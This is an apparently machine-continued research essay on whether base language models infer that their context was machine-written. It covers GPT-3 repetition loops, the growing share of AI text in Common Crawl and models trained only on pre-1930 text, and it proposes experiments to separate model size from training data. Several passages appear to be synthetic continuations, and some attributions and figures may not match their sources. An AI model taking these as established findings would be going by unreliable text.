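Repetition is an even subtler cue, because no single word in a loop looks machine-written. In one of janus's attempts to have GPT-3 write documentation for Loom, the output repeated the word "and" on line after line, then continued with the opening of an essay about how to use GPT-2.

GPT-3's training data explain this. They included web pages about GPT-2, many of which quoted samples where GPT-2 kept repeating the same sentence. Few other pages contain loops like that, so once GPT-3 had repeated a word several times by accident, a page quoting GPT-2 became one of the likelier sources for its context. On such a page, the human writer eventually ends the quotation and goes back to discussing the model, so GPT-3 wrote a sentence of that discussion.

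The continuation therefore implies that a language model wrote the loop and a person wrote the sentence after it. This is better evidence that GPT-3 inferred machine authorship than the mobile phone in the Victorian story, which led GPT-3 towards a human author's dream or simulation. It does not support the claim that GPT-3 recognised itself, because the continuation names GPT-3's predecessor, the only one of the two models that GPT-3's training data could describe.

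This evidence is also anecdotal, because there is no count of how many loops ended in a remark about GPT-2 and how many continued. Loops were common at low temperatures. Hubinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's base model davinci produced a lot of repetition and memorised text at temperature zero. An experimenter could insert a loop into a human-written essay and measure the probability of the words "language model" in the next sentence. A song chorus repeated the same number of times would be a suitable control.

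Repetitive loops may be a weaker cue for recent base models. How strongly a loop suggests a machine author depends on how much more often machines loop than people do, and much of the machine text now on the web comes from chat models, which rarely loop. A model trained on that text might associate machine authors with tidy lists and stock phrases, and loops with models from around 2020.

### Machine text in the training data

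Visokay and colleagues based their estimate on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training text. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran two AI detectors on English pages and one on the rest, then corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Crawls from before 2022 helped them estimate false positives, since hardly any of those pages could have been machine-written. The share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

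The 24% figure doesn't measure the share of machine-written tokens in any model's training data, because it includes pages that AI only edited, and because developers filter web pages and mix them with other sources before training. Each snapshot also includes many old pages, so the share among pages written in 2026 is probably higher.

Some developers deliberately add machine-written text to the pretraining data. The Qwen2 technical report, quoted by commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too*, says that Qwen models helped to synthesise Qwen2's pretraining data, which included "high-quality multi-task instruction data". A model trained this way is still a base model in that it has only learned to predict text, but some of that text shows how to answer instructions.

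When developers don't publish their training data, a model's output can give clues about it. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024), a blog post, examined what several models were most likely to write when given an empty prompt. The Llama 3 8B base model wrote an arithmetic question with multiple-choice options and an answer, which is unusual for a web page and suggests that Meta had added test-like material. Mistral's base model wrote a list of things to do in Tulsa. But the method is unreliable. For example, a model fine-tuned on a large set of instructions wrote an article on how to build a birdhouse.

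Dialogue with AI systems was still rare in the pretraining text that Šekrst examined. Phrases that report a chatbot's speech, such as "the chatbot said", occurred about 0.5 times per billion tokens in Dolma and 0.4 times in the older Pile.

No study appears to have measured whether base models name an AI author more readily after training on more machine text. The indirect evidence is mixed. OLMo 2 claimed to be an AI more often than Pythia, which had older training data, and Llama 3 named OpenAI as its creator. But in a study of three models, LLaMA 1 refused requests at about the average rate, although the other two had newer training data.

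Training on more machine-written text won't necessarily lead a model to write "AI" in a byline, because people who publish machine-written articles often sign them with a human name or leave them unsigned. A base model trained on many such pages could become much better at predicting machine prose and still produce a byline like "Sarah Miller". A test that looked only at the byline would miss the inference about authorship that the model had made in its predictions of style.

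### Models that have read no machine text

A base model that has never read machine text would be a useful control, and several now exist because historians and hobbyists have trained models only on old documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares some of them by bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, relative to the text's length. The last column of the table shows how much bits per byte rises on text written after each model's cutoff.

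| Model | Parameters | Latest training text | Rise on later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 base | 13 billion | 1930 | 41% |
| TypewriterLM base | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 30% |
| GPT-1900 base | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 2023 | 42% |

None of the three historical models could have learned from its training data what a language model is or how one writes. Their predictions might still change as they read their own output, like those of the modern base models whose entropy rose in the study by Cao and colleagues. Nobody appears to have compared this change in TypewriterLM and a modern model of similar ability. If it were equally large in both, it would not depend on having learned about machine authors. If it appeared only in the modern model, an inference about authorship would be a better explanation.

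Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1890 is no substitute for using a model trained only on text from the period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, points out that a modern model has to suppress what it learned about later events. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a model trained on data up to 2022 reads about a nuclear war in 2020. Its training data indicates that no such war happened, so it may treat the text as fiction.

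Both historical and modern models are worse at predicting text from after their cutoff (last column of the table). A test must therefore use human-written text from the model's period, or it will not separate the effect of the text's date from the effect of its author.

The supply of old text also limits a model's size. By the rule of thumb in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a million words can support about 100,000 parameters, so its 3.1 billion words would support about 310 million. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It reproduced the period's style well, but its continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's. A weaker model leaves more mistakes in its context, so it needs to be compared with a modern model that writes equally badly.

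Hubinger and colleagues also discuss removing machine-written text from modern data. The model would then learn from human authors that AI systems exist, but would never see their output. They hope such a model would learn never to predict an AI author, but warn that any machine-written text left in the data would undermine this.

A filter for machine-written pages would almost certainly leave some in the training data. Suppose machines wrote 24% of the pages, and the filter removes 80% of those and 5% of the human-written ones. Machine-written pages would still make up about 6% of the remainder. These would be the ones that most resemble human writing, so the model might learn that machine text looks human.

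### Separating size from training data

Newer base models are usually larger than older ones, and their training data contains more machine-written text and more writing about language models. Either difference could explain why, as janus reports, text from the GPT-4 base model became self-referential sooner than text from earlier models.

The table gives an invented example in which the newer training data raise the prior probability of a machine author from 0.1% to 10%, and the larger model extracts twice as much evidence from each token. Each cell gives the number of tokens needed to make the odds even.

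| | Older training data | Newer training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (0.01 nats per token) | 691 | 220 |
| Large model (0.02 nats per token) | 345 | 110 |

A comparison between generations shows only the fall from 691 tokens to 110. In this example, the newer data cut the number to about a third and the larger size halved it, but the total fall would be the same if size had cut it to a quarter and the data had a much smaller effect. Separating the two effects requires the other two cells, where only the data or only the size changes.

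To fill in a row, an experimenter would keep the model's size and the number of training tokens fixed and vary the data. For example, machine-written pages could replace 0%, 1% or 10% of the human-written ones. The replacements should cover the same subjects, because recent human writing discusses language models far more, and that alone could make a model more likely to mention them. Training one model on machine-written pages with accurate bylines and another on the same pages without bylines would show whether a model needs labels to learn to name an AI author.

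An ideal predictor's prior for machine authorship depends on the share of machine text in its training data. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run would not test this effect if the data mixture stays the same, because later checkpoints have read more machine text in total but not a larger share. A constant share may be one reason OLMo 2's claims to be an AI levelled off during training instead of rising steadily.

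To fill in a column, the experimenter would keep the training data fixed and vary model size. The Pythia models come in several sizes, all trained on the Pile. But the Pile contains so little text from AI assistants that these models could show the effect of size only where the prior probability of a machine author is very low. The experiment would also need a second family of models trained on recent data.

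A small version of this experiment, with six models the size of GPT-1914, would cost less than $9,000. GPT-1914 took 90 hours to train on eight graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $1,440. But Šekrst's results come from models of about the same size, which rarely produced text in the voice of an AI outside a story. An experiment at that scale should therefore measure probabilities directly, since counting examples in the models' output might yield too few cases to compare.
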